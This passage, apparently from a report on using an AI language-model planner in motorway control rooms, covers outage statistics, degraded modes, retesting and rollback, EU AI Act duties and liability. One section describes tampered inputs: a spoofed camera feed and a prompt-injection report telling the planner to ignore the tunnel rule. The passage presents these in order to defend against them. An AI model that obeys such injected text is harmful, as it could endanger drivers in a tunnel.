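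In 2025 there were 280 outages on motorways without a hard shoulder, an average of one every 31 hours. Of these, 207 were power outages and 73 were system outages. The log is a rough guide to danger, because some outages affect no roadside equipment. Maintenance of the traffic management software DYNAC was logged as a 31-day outage, but it affected drivers on only one night, from 23:00 to 05:30. Night work disturbs the fewest drivers, but it also removes technology when few people are there to report a stopped vehicle, such as the lorry with the flammable load.

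Electricity companies have to warn National Highways of planned power cuts only where the supply has a meter. National Highways has been installing meters, and the share of outages that were planned rose from 29% in 2024 to 44% in 2025. But total outages rose from 146 to 207, so unplanned outages also increased, from about 104 to about 116. Better recording could explain part of the increase.

### Degraded modes for the lorry

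A degraded mode is the planned way of working when the system, or equipment it relies on, is faulty or unavailable. To use it, the operator has to know that something has failed, but a blank panel could mean either that the road is clear or that the server has crashed.

The system should send a signal every few seconds, even when it has nothing to report. A separate program on a different server should monitor that signal and put a warning on the operator's screen if it stops. Each plan should also display the age of the oldest fact it uses, since a new plan can use old data.

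| What has failed | What the operator sees | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | "No plans since 01:52" | Confirms the lorry on camera, closes lane 1 and follows the written tunnel procedure |
| Live data | Plan greyed out, with its age | Ignores the plan and works as if the planner had failed |
| Cameras | Alarm marked "cannot verify" | Leaves the automatic warning on, lowers the limit and sends a traffic officer |
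| Alarm | Stretch marked "not monitored" | Searches the stretch by camera until the alarm returns |
| Signs and signals | Stretch marked "no signals" | Uses the last working sign upstream and asks traffic officers or police to close the lane |
| All of these | Stretch marked "blind" | Lowers the limit upstream, sends patrols and considers closing lane 1 in advance |

The road operator can calculate how much protection a fallback gives. If an operator looks at each of 50 cameras for ten seconds, a full round takes 500 seconds, and a stopped vehicle waits an average of 250 seconds to be seen. Closing the lane takes another 180 seconds, so the vehicle is unprotected for 430 seconds on average. The earlier calculation gave 200 seconds with an alarm and 1,200 without one, so a camera search keeps much of the alarm's benefit, provided the operator can recognise a dark lorry in ten seconds. The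 search also fully occupies one person on a night shift that may have five people. Searching only the ten cameras nearest the tunnel would cut the average wait there to 50 seconds.

Lower speed limits help because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 50 mph needs about half the distance to brake that it needs at 70. National Highways also closes lanes during outages where appropriate. Closing lane 1 along a blind stretch in effect restores the hard shoulder. At 02:10 this would delay few drivers, but in the rush hour it could cause a queue and further collisions.

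Patrols are slower. In December 2025, traffic officers took an average of 8 minutes 38 seconds to reach an incident, and they can reach only incidents that they find or that someone has reported.

Operators also need a procedure for the end of a radar outage. The radar raises an alarm when it detects a vehicle coming to a stop, so it may never raise one for a lorry that stopped during the outage. An operator should check the whole stretch by camera before cancelling the lower speed limit.

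### Changes to a learned model

Engineers can often show that a change to conventional software affects only one function. But retraining an image model can change its response to any image, and adding one sentence to a language model's prompt (the written instructions it receives with each incident) can change any plan it produces. The amount of retesting should depend on what a change could affect, even if the change looks small.

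| Change | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New detection model | Full detection test, including night stops, then shadow operation |
| New language model or prompt | 299 new cases without an unsafe plan, the separate sets for dangerous incidents, then shadow operation |
| New alarm threshold | Detection rate, false alarms and operators' response |
| New lane layout, map or camera position | Location check for every camera and closure affected |
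| New screen design | Timed trials with planted errors |
| Security patch outside the model | Regression set |

A regression set is a fixed collection of cases that every version must pass. It should include each past failure and near miss, as well as ordinary incidents around the tunnel. Every version needs this check because an update can be safer on average and still fail in cases the old version handled safely. Suppose the old planner was unsafe in 50 of 1,000 cases and the new one is unsafe in 30. If the old planner handled 20 of those 30 safely, operators now face 20 errors that their experience has not prepared them for. Passing the regression set does not replace testing on new cases.

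Rollback means returning to the last approved version. The control centre has to keep that version together with its prompt, thresholds and map, because an old planner with a new map is an untested combination. Staff should practise rolling back, and someone on the night shift needs the authority to order it.

None of this assurance holds if the model can change without notice. Many planners could rely on a language model that another company hosts and updates without changing its name. After a silent update, the 299 safe plans are evidence only about the old model. The rate at which operators catch errors may also be out of date, and investigators may be unable to reproduce advice given before the update.

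The road operator can check for unannounced changes to the model by running the same 30 incidents every night and comparing the safety-critical actions it recommends with the approved answers. The first night's run has a 96% chance of detecting an update that changes those actions in 10% of incidents, but only a 45% chance if the update changes them in 2%. The road operator can avoid the problem by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers, but it must then maintain that copy.

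The AI Act partly covers updates to a system in service. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the first conformity assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The provider must describe any planned changes in the instructions for use. After an unannounced update, nobody knows whether it affected compliance, and therefore whether the system needs a new assessment.

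Article 25 requires the planner's provider to have a written agreement with the model's supplier, covering the information and technical access needed for compliance. The agreement should specify a fixed model version, a notice period for updates and a right to refuse them. A road operator that makes a substantial modification, for instance by retraining the planner on its own logs, becomes the provider.

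### Tampered inputs

An attacker can cause false advice by changing the data the planner receives, without breaking into the planner itself. For example, replacing the live camera picture with a recording of an empty road would hide a lorry from both the AI and the operator. Operators can check the picture against traffic sensors. If the sensors on either side of the camera each count ten vehicles in a minute and the picture shows none, the picture is wrong. This check is weaker when the road is nearly empty.

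Language models are also vulnerable because they read incident reports as text. A false report could state that the tunnel is already closed, or it could contain an instruction to ignore the tunnel rule, which is known as prompt injection. Filters may miss such text. The separate software that checks closures should therefore accept no free text and take the tunnel's status directly from the tunnel's control system. An operator who suspects tampering should treat the affected source as failed and switch to the degraded mode for that source.

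Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting. A road operator should ask its suppliers to send it the same warnings, because it may need to take a compromised camera out of service immediately.

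### Logs and incident reports

Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires automatic logging, lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, so the contract has to specify what a planner records. To reconstruct the advice given at 02:10, an investigator would need:

- the versions of the model, prompt and map
- every input, with the time it describes and the time it arrived
- the plan, any rule that blocked part of it, and what the screen displayed
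- what the operator opened, changed and accepted, and when

Article 19 requires the provider to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the road operator, but this is a short period for recording rare events. If one stop in 500 involves a dangerous load near the tunnel, a road with 100 stops a month would have about one such incident in six months of logs. Court cases can also last for years, so the road operator should keep the records of any injury or unsafe plan for longer, where data protection law allows.

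Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system's performance throughout its life under a written plan. The road operator holds much of the data this requires, but the article says only that deployers "may" provide it, so the contract should require the operator to share it. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin, to issue guidance with a template for the plan.

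Article 73 sets deadlines for providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act in the country where the incident happened.

| Result of the incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

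A motorway closure that ends the next morning is probably not irreversible, so the two-day reporting limit would seldom apply. The reporting period starts when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The road operator must inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. If the road operator cannot reach the provider, it must report the incident itself. The first report may be incomplete.

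The definition covers incidents that an AI system leads to "directly or indirectly", so the duty to report still applies when an operator has approved a bad plan. Failing to detect a lorry could also count, since the Commission treats false negatives as malfunctions in its draft guidelines on classification.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives early warning of harmful patterns as one aim of reporting, but the duty to report begins only after serious harm. If a bad closure fills a tunnel with traffic and everyone drives out unhurt, Article 73 requires no report. The near miss could still require the road operator to suspend the system under Article 26 and to tell the provider and the authority without undue delay.

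### Who investigates and who is responsible

Suppose the operator accepts a closure beside the lorry, traffic stops inside the tunnel, and a driver dies in a collision there. The police would look for offences, and in England a coroner would establish how the driver died. Under the AI Act, the provider investigates its own system. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of the incident report. It can demand documents and training data and, if other checks are not enough, the source code. When one company supplies both an AI system and its general-purpose model, the Act mostly assigns this role to the Commission's AI Office, but national authorities keep it for road traffic systems such as the planner.

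After an incident, there may be no investigator who follows the whole sequence from the camera to the planner, the operator and the sign. In Britain, specialist investigators have long looked for the causes of rail, air and sea accidents without assigning blame, but the police have handled most road crashes. The police may not ask for the planner's log unless someone tells them it exists.

The provider also has an interest in the investigation's result. Under Article 73, it must inform the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later evaluation of the causes. The road operator should stop using the planner at once and save its own copy of the software version, logs and camera footage before rolling back the software.

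The AI Act does not settle who pays compensation, which depends on other liability law. Its duties do indicate where an inquiry should start.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The planner broke the tunnel rule in conditions the supplier had declared suitable | Supplier |
| The supplier knew of a fault and did not tell its customers | Supplier |
| The road operator's camera record named the wrong carriageway | Road operator |
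| Managers allowed night use before approving it | Road operator |
| One person had two other calls and no time to check | Road operator |
| An operator with time and a clear warning ignored it | Individual operator |

Several rows can apply to the same crash. For example, the road operator's camera record may have been wrong, and the supplier may have omitted a check that would have caught the error.

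Investigators could judge the operator on duty fairly by replaying the incident to ten other trained operators who do not know how it ended, with the same screen, phone calls and time limit. If seven of them accept the same closure, disciplining the operator on duty would not remove the cause of the crash.
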